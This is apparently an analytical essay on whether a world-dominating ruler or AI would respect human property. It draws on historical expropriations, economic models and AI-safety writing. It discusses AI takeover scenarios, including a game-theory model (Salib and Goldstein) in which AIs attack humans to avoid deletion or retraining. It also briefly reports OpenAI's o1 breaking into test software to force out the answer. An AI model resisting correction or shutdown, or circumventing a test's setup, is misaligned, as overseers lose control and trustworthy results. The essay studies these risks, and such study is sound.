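Ko and colleagues built a model in which governments decide how much to spend on armies and where to base them. In the model, a severe threat from one direction favours a single large state, while weaker threats from several sides favour smaller ones. China faced mounted nomads from the northern steppe, whereas invaders reached Europe from the north, east and south. Using historical records, they estimated that each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability that China was unified by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. China averaged about 2.5 such attacks per decade.

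The model also predicts that a unified empire will grow faster in peacetime but suffer worse collapses. Population estimates fit the prediction about collapses. China's population fell by about 30 million, or roughly a third, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol invasions. After the fall of Rome, Europe as a whole had only one collapse on that scale, the Black Death. Ko and colleagues conjecture that such disasters kept interrupting China's technological progress because most technical knowledge was unwritten and died with the people who had it.

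This last step is the weakest. The statistical test concerns why China unified and does not directly measure how unification affected its economy. The population figures are rough, and they compare only two regions, which differed in many other ways. Ko and colleagues accept that civil service examinations also helped keep China united and that the Catholic Church helped keep Europe divided. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, by Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, examines another possible cause, Diamond's suggestion that "fractured land" kept Europe divided. Others have pointed out that China is on average more mountainous than Europe. If Europe's geography helped its economy in other ways, such as by making sea transport cheap, political division deserves less of the credit.

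A singleton would have no invaders, so it would avoid the disasters that Ko and colleagues blame for China's setbacks. But the problem Diamond describes would get worse, because if the ruler banned a line of research, nobody in another country could continue it.

### War communism and the retreat from it

Soviet Russia is the clearest case of a government that abolished most exchange and then restored some of it. Between 1918 and 1921, under the policy of war communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and outlawed private trade. Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights*, on why machines might respect human ownership, cites the episode as proof that economic activity collapses when rulers abolish property. It notes that the Bolsheviks' 1919 programme promised measures "paving the way for the abolition of money", and that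 Lenin gave up the attempt within a few years.

By 1921 Russia's large-scale industry was producing only about a fifth of what it had produced in 1913, and a famine was beginning that would kill millions. But the country had been at war almost continuously since 1914. During the civil war, shifting front lines cut factories off from coal, oil and cotton, and foreign governments blockaded the ports. Output would have fallen steeply under any economic policy, so the comparison with 1913 greatly overstates the effect of abolishing property.

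People's behavior is better evidence of the policy's own effect. Peasants who expected the state to take their surplus grain had little reason to grow any, and many sowed less. The official ration would not have kept city dwellers alive, and they went on buying food illegally. Both are what we would expect from the saver's sum when a surplus is almost certain to be lost each year.

In March 1921 Lenin introduced the New Economic Policy. The state replaced requisitioning with a fixed tax and let peasants sell whatever they had left. It legalised private shops and small workshops, but kept the banks, foreign trade and large industry for itself. By about 1926 industry had regained its pre-war output. Part of this recovery must have come from the return of peace, since war had caused part of the fall.

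Lenin's reasons for retreating are more relevant to a singleton than the amount of output he recovered. Peasants were in revolt in several provinces, and in the month he retreated, sailors mutinied at Kronstadt, a naval base that had been a Bolshevik stronghold. The government was losing revenue and risked losing power. A ruler that nobody could overthrow would face only the loss of revenue.

The retreat ended in the late 1920s, when Stalin suppressed private trade and forced peasants onto collective farms. Another terrible famine followed, but he kept the collective farms. Assadi argues that every functional complex economy depends on secure property rights, and he answers the Soviet case by noting that the state later tolerated limited ones. Collective farmers did keep small plots and could sell what they grew there. But the steel mills had no private owners, and the Soviet Union remained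 an industrial power for six more decades. It was poorer than its rivals and far more brutal, yet it could do what its rulers most wanted. Caplan notes that Stalin acquired nuclear weapons with amazing speed by giving them priority over everything else in the economy.

### Conquerors and conquered owners

People just defeated by a singleton would be in much the same position as people in a newly conquered colony. Assadi observes that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The British did not confiscate all property in India, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948.

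British rule in India did not make ownership secure. In Bengal in 1793, the East India Company recognised local landlords as the owners of their estates, in return for a land tax that it promised never to raise. It auctioned off the estates of landlords who failed to pay. The Company wanted revenue and had far too few officials to manage the villages itself, so it needed the landlords. In 1858, after a great rebellion, the British governor-general declared nearly all the land in the northern province of Oudh confiscated. His government then gave most of it back to landlords who submitted. Those landlords kept their estates because the British found them useful, and the proclamation had shown that they could quickly lose their land.

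Tasmania is Assadi's best example of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. British settlers arrived in 1803, and within about thirty years they had killed or driven out almost all of the island's inhabitants. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, negotiated with the surviving groups and persuaded most of them to move to Flinders Island, where many soon died of disease. Assadi is therefore wrong that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He is also wrong to compare them to people of half a million years ago, since they were modern humans whose ancestors had lived on the island for tens of thousands of years. Their descendants live in Tasmania today.

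A more likely explanation is that the settlers had no economic use for the people they dispossessed. They wanted the land for sheep and had convicts to do the work. In India, by contrast, the largest single source of British revenue was the tax on land that Indians farmed. Population size also mattered. Tasmania had only a few thousand inhabitants, while India had well over a hundred million, and no British army could have removed them all.

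Expropriation can also hurt the side that carries it out. The United States had made treaties with the Cherokees and other tribes, but it took their lands in the 1830s anyway. Assadi argues that this made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened the wars that followed. A singleton that had already defeated everyone would have no later opponents to persuade, so it would lose less by breaking its word. Its only loss would be what its subjects stopped producing once they no longer trusted it.

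### Range and frequency

All of these governments were far stronger than any single owner, but they differed enormously in what they left to their subjects. Their history shows that overwhelming power doesn't always destroy markets and that a ruler's self-interest doesn't always preserve them. We can't estimate from these cases how often a singleton would do either, because they are a handful of famous examples chosen for their differences. The rulers also influenced one another; Mao's government, for instance, began by copying Stalin's.

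Caplan is unusual in having put numbers on part of the question. He gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He put the probability at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. He admits that such figures involve a good deal of guesswork. Taken at face value, they imply a 75% chance that a united world would avoid this outcome, but that 75% includes short-lived tyrannies, milder dictatorships and world republics, and Caplan does not estimate how many of them would keep private property.

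Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's division into states does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but he worried that it might later decay, with no free country left outside to serve as a safety valve. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more sceptical that a totalitarian regime could entrench itself, since it would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. A singleton would by definition have overcome its outside competitors and any resistance that threatened its rule, so this scepticism is mostly about whether a totalitarian singleton could arise, and much less about what it would do with its subjects' property.

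## When the ruler no longer needs other people's work

Olson's revenue-seeking ruler spares its subjects' property because people stop producing if they can't keep enough of what they make. If machines could do their work, seized farms and factories would carry on producing, and the ruler could keep nearly all of the output.

### When seizing pays more than taxing

In the earlier tax example, a ruler that cared only about revenue set a rate of 50% and collected 25 units a year from an economy that could have produced 100. Suppose the same ruler, certain to stay in power, seizes all the assets and runs them itself. After paying its costs it keeps a share k of the original 100 units. Seizure then pays whenever

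100k > 25

or k is above 0.25. The ruler's patience makes no difference here, because both incomes arrive every year for as long as it rules. A patient ruler had good reason to avoid a one-off grab that ended its revenue, but it has no such reason to avoid a seizure that increases its revenue permanently.

The value of k depends on how well the assets run after the seizure and how much it costs to run them. Let q be their new output as a fraction of the original 100 units, and let c be the share of that output that goes to workers, supervisors, guards and repairs. Then

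k = q × (1 − c)

While people do the work, q tends to be low and c high. Workers who gain nothing from extra effort work less hard, and managers hide what they know. The ruler also has to feed and watch its workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If workers kept that share after a seizure, the ruler would gain only if the assets still produced more than 62.5 units. It could pay people less or force them to work, as Stalin did on the collective farms, but then output would probably fall too.

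Machines raise k by improving both numbers. Taking a share of the profits doesn't reduce their output, and running them requires electricity and repairs but no wages. The table uses invented figures to show how the balance could shift.

| Who runs the seized assets | Output | Share spent on running them | k | Ruler's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 60% | 0.20 | 20 |
| People and machines | 60 | 40% | 0.36 | 36 |
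| Machines | 90 | 10% | 0.81 | 81 |

Only in the first row would the ruler do better to tax the owners and collect 25.

Automation would also weaken the restraint on taxes, even if subjects owned the machines. The ruler stopped at 50% because each percentage point of tax reduced output by one unit. If each point reduced output by only a fifth of a unit, output would be 100(1 − 0.2t), where t is the tax rate, and revenue would keep rising until the rate reached 100%. The ruler would then collect all 80 units of output, leaving owners hardly better off than if they had lost the machines.

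Owners might still be worth sparing if they were better than the ruler at finding improvements. Suppose the private economy would grow by 2% a year, while seized assets would never become more productive. To a ruler that discounts the future at 3% a year, tax revenue that starts at 25 and grows with the economy is worth as much as a fixed income of 75, so the ruler would gain from seizure only if k exceeded 0.75. Machines that could do both research and routine work would remove this protection too.

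The ruler's motive to respect property rights would probably disappear for some assets long before others. A solar farm runs much the same whoever owns it, whereas a restaurant may lose its customers if the cook leaves. A ruler that had automated mining and power generation could therefore gain by seizing mines and power stations while it still had good reason to leave restaurants alone.

### Guards, officials and customers

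Governments have also needed people to enforce their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government can't do too much harm to the population it recruits them from. A ruler that confiscates farms, for example, may lose the soldiers whose parents own farms. Past regimes have seized property on a huge scale, but their reliance on people limited how badly they could treat everyone at once, and automated police and soldiers would remove that limit.

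A singleton would face less pressure to automate than today's states do. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace people partly because those that don't will fall behind rivals that do. A ruler without rivals could keep human soldiers and judges even if machines were cheaper. But a ruler that wanted to seize property would be the least likely to keep soldiers who might refuse to help.

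In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that the rich and powerful have always depended on the people who work for them. A feudal lord specialised in violence, so he needed peasants to grow his food, as well as a steward and a blacksmith. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites supported public education and healthcare because they needed skilled workers, and they gave up some wealth and power to prevent unrest. Carvalho thinks AI and robots could end this dependence, and that the powerful might then be able to expropriate everyone else. He presents this as an extreme outcome and does not predict it.

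One of his examples shows how markets could shrink even if no one's property is seized. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars and uses the profit to buy food and clothing and to hire cooks and gardeners. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots, which would grow food and cotton on the family's own land. The family would no longer buy anything, and the state would have no sales or wages to tax. A singleton could do the same on a larger scale, and its subjects might then lose their biggest customer even if they kept their shops.

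### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from something other than their subjects' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most rely on oil. *The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AGI would put every government and large company in a similar position. As machines replaced people in economically and militarily important work, states and firms would lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people, who would then lose much of their prosperity and political voice.

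The comparison draws on research into the "resource curse", the harm that natural wealth can do to a country's economy, society or politics. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018) reports that most published studies fit the idea, but that researchers disagree considerably about how the harm happens. The apparent symptoms include less accountable governments, more corruption and a greater risk of civil war.

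Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the political part of this. They assembled long historical records to compare each country with its own past, and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. The version published in 2011 explains why earlier comparisons between countries could mislead. Countries that rely on oil may differ from others in lasting ways that the data don't capture. A badly governed country, for instance, might rely on oil because bad government had already kept it from developing anything else.

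*The Big Oil Change* reanalyzes Haber and Menaldo's data and models and finds a pronounced resource curse since about 1980, though it accepts that they might be right about the years before the 1970s. It attributes the change to events in the 1970s that let governments in developing countries capture oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If this is correct, oil began to hold back democracy once the money reached the rulers, as the comparison with AI would predict. This also fits the reasoning about k, because an oil well is a good example of an asset a government can seize and keep running with few workers.

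These studies measure democracy, though, and a singleton's subjects might keep their property without having a vote. Saudi Arabia and Oman are not democracies, but private shops, banks and building firms do business in both. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for taxes on the use of AI, exaggerates when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

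The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to what each ruler feared. Autocrats with oil money tend to neglect the population unless they face a credible threat of revolt, when they may buy support with public services. A singleton by definition faces no such threat, so on this account its subjects would have more reason to expect the neglect seen in Equatorial Guinea than the public services seen in Oman.

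Norway treated its people well for a different reason. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. *Position* similarly urges governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. A world republic that established good institutions before automation might keep them afterwards. But its citizens could no longer back up their votes by withholding work or taxes, and a law that the ruler could repeal would not protect them.

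### How little it might cost to leave people alone

Once a ruler has an enormous income from elsewhere, it gains very little by seizing a barber's shop. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, based a hopeful argument on this kind of abundance in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He considers what happens to conflicts over resources when AI is about to multiply production a thousandfold.

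Suppose two parties each hold half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other still gets 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Drexler calls the range of outcomes in which everyone gains hugely "Paretotopia", after the economist's idea of a change that leaves nobody worse off.

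He also assumes, for illustration, that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling adds the same value. An equal split of the larger total takes each party from half a unit to 500, or almost ten doublings. Taking everything would add just one more. If a party that tried to take everything and failed kept only its original half unit, it should try only if its chance of success was above 91%. If the total grew by 50% instead, a chance above 37% would be enough. Drexler's 2024 essay of the same name makes the same general point, that the prospect of much greater resources can reduce the incentive for greed and conflict.

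But an established singleton has already won, so its chance of success is close to 100%. It faces little of the risk of losing that restrains parties still bargaining over who will rule. The assumption about doublings also fits a person choosing between houses better than a ruler that wants as many telescopes as possible, because such a ruler would value its second thousand telescopes as much as its first. For this ruler, the only part of the argument that still holds is that sparing its subjects would take a small share of its resources.

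How much the ruler would give up by respecting property depends on what people get to keep. If production grew a thousandfold, leaving people what they have today would take 0.1% of the total. Drexler suggested a more generous arrangement, in which the world could end poverty while preserving relative wealth, so that billionaires would build starships and the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. The ruler would also have to give up all the growth to keep everyone's share the same. A woman who kept only her orchard would live as well as before, but her share of the world's wealth would shrink to a thousandth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment, because people stay comfortable but lose influence over what the economy produces.

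A singleton would also give up much more at first by leaving its subjects' property alone. It might start with nothing beyond Earth, and its subjects' mines and power stations could be most of what it needed to expand into space. Sparing them until it had grown rich elsewhere would slow its growth, so any ruler in a hurry would be tempted to take them before then.

### The price of sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people should not rely on superintelligent machines sparing them merely because doing so would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI, 2024), he responds to enthusiasts for rapid AI development who argued that such machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines machines that surround the Sun with collectors to capture all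 its light. They would have to leave a gap in the collectors to keep Earth lit.

The gap would cost them the share of sunlight that reaches Earth. A planet of radius R at a distance D from the Sun blocks a disc of area πR², out of a sphere of area 4πD². Its share is therefore

R² / (4D²)

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun about 150 billion metres, so it receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or roughly one part in 2.2 billion. This agrees with Yudkowsky's figure. He compares asking machines to leave us that light to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77, which is the correct proportion. Arnault could afford $77, but he would not pay it for something he had no interest in, and Yudkowsky argues that machines would not give up sunlight for people they did not care about.

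As a reply to the claim that abundance alone would protect people, this is convincing. It also shows how little concern would be enough. A ruler willing to give up a billionth of its income to keep its subjects alive would leave the gap, since the gap costs less than half of that. Yudkowsky goes further and says that a ruler that cared would not need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. (Growing their food takes at least a hundred times more, because crops store only around 1% of the light, but even that is a small fraction of what Earth receives.)

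Yudkowsky and Drexler therefore agree more than they seem to about how much a ruler would give up by sparing people. If Drexler is right, a ruler with some reason to respect its subjects' property has little excuse not to. But Yudkowsky shows that the ruler needs a reason beyond the sacrifice being small.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The ruler might still preserve market exchange because it gains from trade. According to the principle of comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose the ruler's machines can make 100 loaves or 10 baskets in an hour, while a woman working by hand can make one loaf or one basket. The ruler gives up 10 loaves for each basket it makes, while she gives up only one. If she sells baskets to the ruler for five loaves each, she gets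 five loaves for an hour's work instead of the one she could make herself, and the ruler saves five loaves on every basket.

Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that she can live on what she earns. Suppose a machine could do her day's work for £1 of electricity and repairs. Nobody would pay her more than £1 a day, and if food cost £3 a day she would starve. Hiring her for 90p would still benefit both sides if she had no other work. Food might become expensive even in a very rich economy, because food production would compete with machines for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could struggle to afford necessities for this reason while the economy boomed.

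Yudkowsky makes the same point about horses. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage remained true after people invented cars, but a horse's work was not always worth the cost of its feed, and many horses went to slaughter. The usual arithmetic assumes that both parties survive even if their work doesn't pay for their food.

Comparative advantage also doesn't protect her from seizure, because it only compares trading with not trading, and the ruler could also take what she owns. Suppose she owns a field that grows £3 worth of food a day, and the ruler could earn £50 a day by covering it with solar panels. If the ruler rented the field for £10 a day, both would be better off than without a deal. But if the ruler took the field, it would save the rent, minus the cost of evicting her.

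A secure owner could buy her food with the £10 rent and would not need a wage, but someone with no property would have to rely on gifts. Full automation would therefore make ownership more important to the subjects just when the ruler had lost its financial reason to respect property rights.

### What the ruler wants

Once the ruler stops needing its subjects' work, what happens to their property depends mainly on its aims.

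A ruler that valued its subjects' choices would keep exchange even if it could supply everyone's needs directly. People would still want things that machines can't make more of, such as a house on a particular bay or an evening with a particular singer, and would value them differently. Letting them trade would respect those differences. Such a ruler could also offer the best protection against expropriation, provided its values didn't change.

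A ruler that valued its subjects' choices would still have to decide which ones to protect. If one family had bought a whole bay before machines took over, upholding its title would limit what everyone else could do there. A subject who gambled away her savings could not earn them back by working, so the ruler might forbid people to sell some of what they owned. That would restrict their property rights to preserve their later choices. Valuing choice is therefore a stronger reason to preserve exchange than to preserve any particular distribution of property.

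A ruler that was indifferent to its subjects, but wanted only a limited amount for itself, might leave markets alone because they were harmless. If all it wanted was an observatory on the Moon, it would have no reason to interfere with street traders in Lagos. It would also have little reason to settle their disputes, so they might have to rely on reputation for any deal that took time to complete. The ruler would probably step in only if someone's fortune threatened its supremacy or if it wanted the land they traded on.

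If an indifferent ruler wanted as much as possible of something, it would eventually want the land, metal and energy that its subjects were using. It would have no more reason to leave them a market than to leave them anything else. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent machines to be like this, because companies make more money from systems that pursue hard problems relentlessly. He cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software that had failed to start. The model found a way to restart the software and make it output the answer. The test is decent evidence that training can make a model persist at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that a machine would want unlimited resources for itself. A human dictator could also have unlimited aims, such as settling as much of space as possible, even if his personal wants were modest.

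An egalitarian ruler would take property for its subjects' sake. Automation would make this easier to justify, because redistribution would no longer discourage much production. In the original tax example, a ruler that taxed everything to share it equally would have had nothing to share, because nobody would have worked. In the automated version, output falls by only a fifth of a unit for each point of tax, so 80 of the 100 units would remain. Automation would therefore remove an efficiency reason for restraint that had applied to greedy and generous rulers alike.

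Exchange could survive this redistribution. The ruler might divide land and machines equally once and then let people trade. A popular singer would soon be richer than her audience. If the ruler wanted people to stay equal, it would have to keep taking back what she earned or give out goods that nobody was allowed to sell. The strictest egalitarian ruler might therefore abolish exchange altogether, even though it cared far more about its subjects than a ruler that ignored their markets.

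## Property rights when several parties share control

A ruler that no longer needs its subjects' work may still have to share power. Suppose a dozen parties run the world together, and any seven could rob the other five. Each might then respect everyone's property, because a party that helps make robbery normal could be robbed next. On this view, property is a truce that protects owners even if they are neither useful nor well liked.

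### Fear of being next

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether the robots obey the same law as people. He compared a world of vastly superior robots to a country where someone might retire. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she wants low prices, company she likes and little danger of theft. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on what they owned if the robots kept the peace with them through the same law that robots used among themselves.

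Hanson explained the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, why robots might keep to that law. Most of us could gang up on today's retirees and take their savings, but this would be hard to organise, and doing it once would make it easier to do again, so everyone would have more reason to fear being the next victim. He had made the same point in a 1994 essay about human minds copied onto computers. If short people killed all the tall ones, he wrote, blond people might be next. He added that predation is harder when the victims are well integrated, because they hear of the plan early and have friends and business partners among the attackers.

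The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that law works because a very large group commits in advance to side with the victim of any attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over the holders of more than half the power, and each party he approaches could report him. Even if he succeeds, the conspirators end up in a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities. Because this mechanism doesn't depend on kindness, it could also restrain machines that lack it.

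The post recognises two weaknesses. An agent stronger than everyone else combined already has a majority by itself, so it need not worry about the law. And if society has one obvious division, such as between humans and machines, the stronger side can rob the weaker without much fear that the robbery will spread. The post therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same laws, so that nobody can tell where the robbery would naturally stop.

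### Trade between humans and machines

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar conclusion about property with a different argument. Under current law an AI system is the property of its owner, who may delete or retrain it. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist, and people who expect this have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players, each of which can either attack or ignore the other. The payoffs in the model are illustrative, and only their order matters.

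| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this game, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving humans alone. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing if they don't. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

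In Salib and Goldstein's model, a right not to be deleted can make obedience worth 1,500 to the AIs, which is more than they would get from a war. Humans keep the other 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 of it, leaving humans with less than 3,000. The promise is also hard to believe, since everything the AIs gain from it would otherwise go to humans.

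Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for basic wrongs. They hope ordinary bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment, would keep the peace between humans and AIs. Each bargain would leave both sides a little richer, and they argue that the total value of future trade would exceed what either side could grab by attacking. They don't think a contract not to fight would work, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it and won.

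Suppose trade adds 100 a year to each side's 3,000, starting this year. Peace is then worth about 6,400 to a side that discounts the future at 3% a year, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. At a discount rate of 10%, peace is worth only 4,100, so attacking is the better choice. Even the patient side should attack if it expects the other to do so, because staying peaceful would leave it with nothing. So in this version trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

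Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, for which a war would be risky. They accept that a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them. A singleton's ruler is that strong by definition. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful even to very capable machines, but that wouldn't protect people's property, as the example of the field and the solar panels showed.

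### Alaska

Guive Assadi, whose essay on AI property rights is the source of several historical cases above, wants the truce to hold even when nobody has any use for human labour. His main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the biggest reason they don't is that a total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere else. He argues that if AIs held wages, shares and land under the same law as people, they would be reluctant to rob people for the same reason.

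Other Americans would gain little by seizing Alaska's wealth. Split among about 340 million of them, it would come to roughly $3,000 each. A woman in Ohio with a $300,000 house would lose on average if the precedent raised her own chance of losing it by more than one percentage point. The same arithmetic suggests that people would be safer as their share of the world's wealth shrank. If a group owned only a thousandth of it, each person who helped seize that share would gain very little, and a slight fear of being next would be enough to deter them.

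But the example can't show that fear of precedent protects Alaskans, because other Americans also have friends in Alaska and would be ashamed to rob it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that examples of this kind can't tell us how much of our restraint towards the weak comes from law and how much comes from empathy, which machines may lack. Taking one group's property also doesn't always make others fear for their own. When the United States took the Cherokees' land, the white farmers who moved in had little reason to think that they would lose their farms next, because the Cherokees had been singled out by race.

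### Cutting out the unproductive

In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan raised a related objection with Assadi. The objection is that property rights are valuable because they encourage useful work, so if humans no longer do any, the AIs could stop protecting the property of everyone who produces nothing. Productive AIs would know that their own property was still safe, because the line between producing something and producing nothing is clear.

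Assadi replied that the productive AIs won't always be productive. If there are three kinds of AI and type A is the least capable, better systems will probably make type A obsolete one day, although it will still own what it saved while it was working. If the AIs have by then established that the unproductive may be robbed, type A will be in the same position as the humans were. An AI that foresees this should therefore defend human property now. So should an AI that wants to retire, though Assadi put little weight on that possibility.

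Filan thought this plausible as long as AI keeps improving, but saw two possible exceptions. Engineers might reach a design that nobody could improve, or upgrades might keep the older AIs useful. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answered that brains didn't evolve to be easy to modify, whereas engineers could design AIs that way.

They also considered a world in which the best AIs do 60% of the work and will never become obsolete. Assadi suggested that if these AIs robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might become afraid and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could then take the weaker AIs' computers too and run more copies of themselves on them, an incentive human conquerors never had. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own computers first. Filan considered this an open question, since valuable computers might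 also be better protected.

Assadi's reply works against a rule that only the productive may own things, but it is much weaker against a rule that only machines may, because an obsolete AI is still a machine and would keep its savings. Assadi answers that most of the ways to divide the world don't lead to war, and that the line between humans and AIs would be most visible if the law treated AIs as slaves. That is a good reason not to draw the line in law, but it doesn't show that a group of AIs looking for an easy victim would fail to notice it.

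He also considers AIs that coordinate well enough to rob people without robbing one another. He argues that even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal, because they hide what they can do and can't always bind their future selves. Big differences in coordination skill don't always lead to robbery either, since Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach and doesn't take his stall. But the ice-cream man has the protection of police and courts, which are stronger than Amazon.

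### When one agent is enough

The truce holds only if several agents could threaten one another. Assadi writes that an AI that could defeat humanity alone and quickly build its own industry would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything," since there would be no other owners to alarm and no economy worth preserving. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a singleton under one ruler to respect property. Such a ruler would leave people's property alone only if its own aims led it to.

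Assadi thinks this case is unlikely because it would probably take a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. Whether that happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that better software means faster research. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the researchers are also twice as fast, so it takes the same amount of time. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

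He thinks there is about a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1. But that record comes from years when companies were also adding chips and data. In an explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, and the AIs would have to produce their own data. He therefore estimates the chance of an explosion at 5–10%.

Assadi admits that the estimates of r are very noisy. The estimate he trusts most is also the lowest. It comes from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers' contributions are on record. In other fields with good measurements, such as soybean yields, r has usually been below 1, although estimates for the semiconductor industry run from 2.5 to 5.

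He last revised the essay in January 2026. In an article published later that year, Salib and Goldstein wrote that AI systems could complete only tasks that take a person less than a day, but that, judging by recent models, progress seemed if anything to be speeding up.

Faster progress is a reason to put more weight on the upper end of Assadi's range. But that progress came while companies were still adding chips and data, so it doesn't show how quickly software would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing. His figure is low mainly because of that limit on chips.

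His estimate isn't the probability of a singleton, because a government could use AI to take control without a software explosion, and an explosion in several companies at once might leave several powerful agents.

### A committee with the world to itself

A singleton can have more than one party inside it. To its subjects a ruling committee is a single power, but its members still have to live with one another. Suppose three members command 3, 4 and 5 units of force. Any two could defeat the third and divide its property. But once only two remained, the stronger could defeat the weaker and take everything. In any pair, then, the weaker partner should refuse to join the attack, so the three leave one another alone. (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed examples of this kind in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* in 2008.)

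If there are also a million subjects who own land but have no force, the committee could take their land and divide it without changing the balance of 3, 4 and 5. No member would be in more danger than before, so the truce that protects the members does not protect the subjects. The Inca state had something like this arrangement, in which royal families held lasting estates and commoners owed labour service.

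The truce among the members could also fail. If the strongest member's force grew from 5 to 8, it could defeat the other two together, and the committee would become a dictatorship. Members who expected this might attack early or insist on rules that limited how much any of them could own. Their property rights might therefore be weaker than they appeared, because such rules could forbid them to build or buy anything that might upset the balance of power.

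Members of some committees would have selfish reasons to protect outsiders' property too. A member who could lose his seat would want former members to keep their property, and one who expected to leave an estate to his children would want heirs to keep theirs. A rule that covered everyone would be harder for his colleagues to reinterpret later than one that covered only former members and heirs, since they couldn't declare that he had never qualified. This reason would be stronger the more often people moved on and off the committee, and strongest in a world republic where any voter could be in the majority one year and the minority the next.

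### Shares and galaxies

Some investors in AI expect their shares to buy moons or even galaxies one day, because they think property rights will survive and growth will be enormous. Scott Alexander, a blogger, has debated this with a critic who finds the idea absurd. The critic argues that property rights are entries in government databases, backed by force, and that superintelligent AI would overturn the present balance of force. A chief executive with an AI that obeyed him alone would be unlikely to step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him. Several AIs might agree on property rules, but humans wouldn't be parties to the agreement. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of shares that existed when it took over.

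Alexander defends the survival of property as only one possibility among many. In his scenario, companies continue to train AI to follow a written specification, much as an employer instructs a good remote worker, and the training succeeds. The specification tells the AI to serve users and obey the law. A chief executive who wanted to become ruler would have to change it publicly or secretly replace the people who train and test the models. Alexander notes that OpenAI's chief executive couldn't even stop earlier safety teams from quitting and founding competitors. If nobody can seize control this way, the new order develops from the existing one, and the people in charge are mostly rich people who don't want to abolish money.

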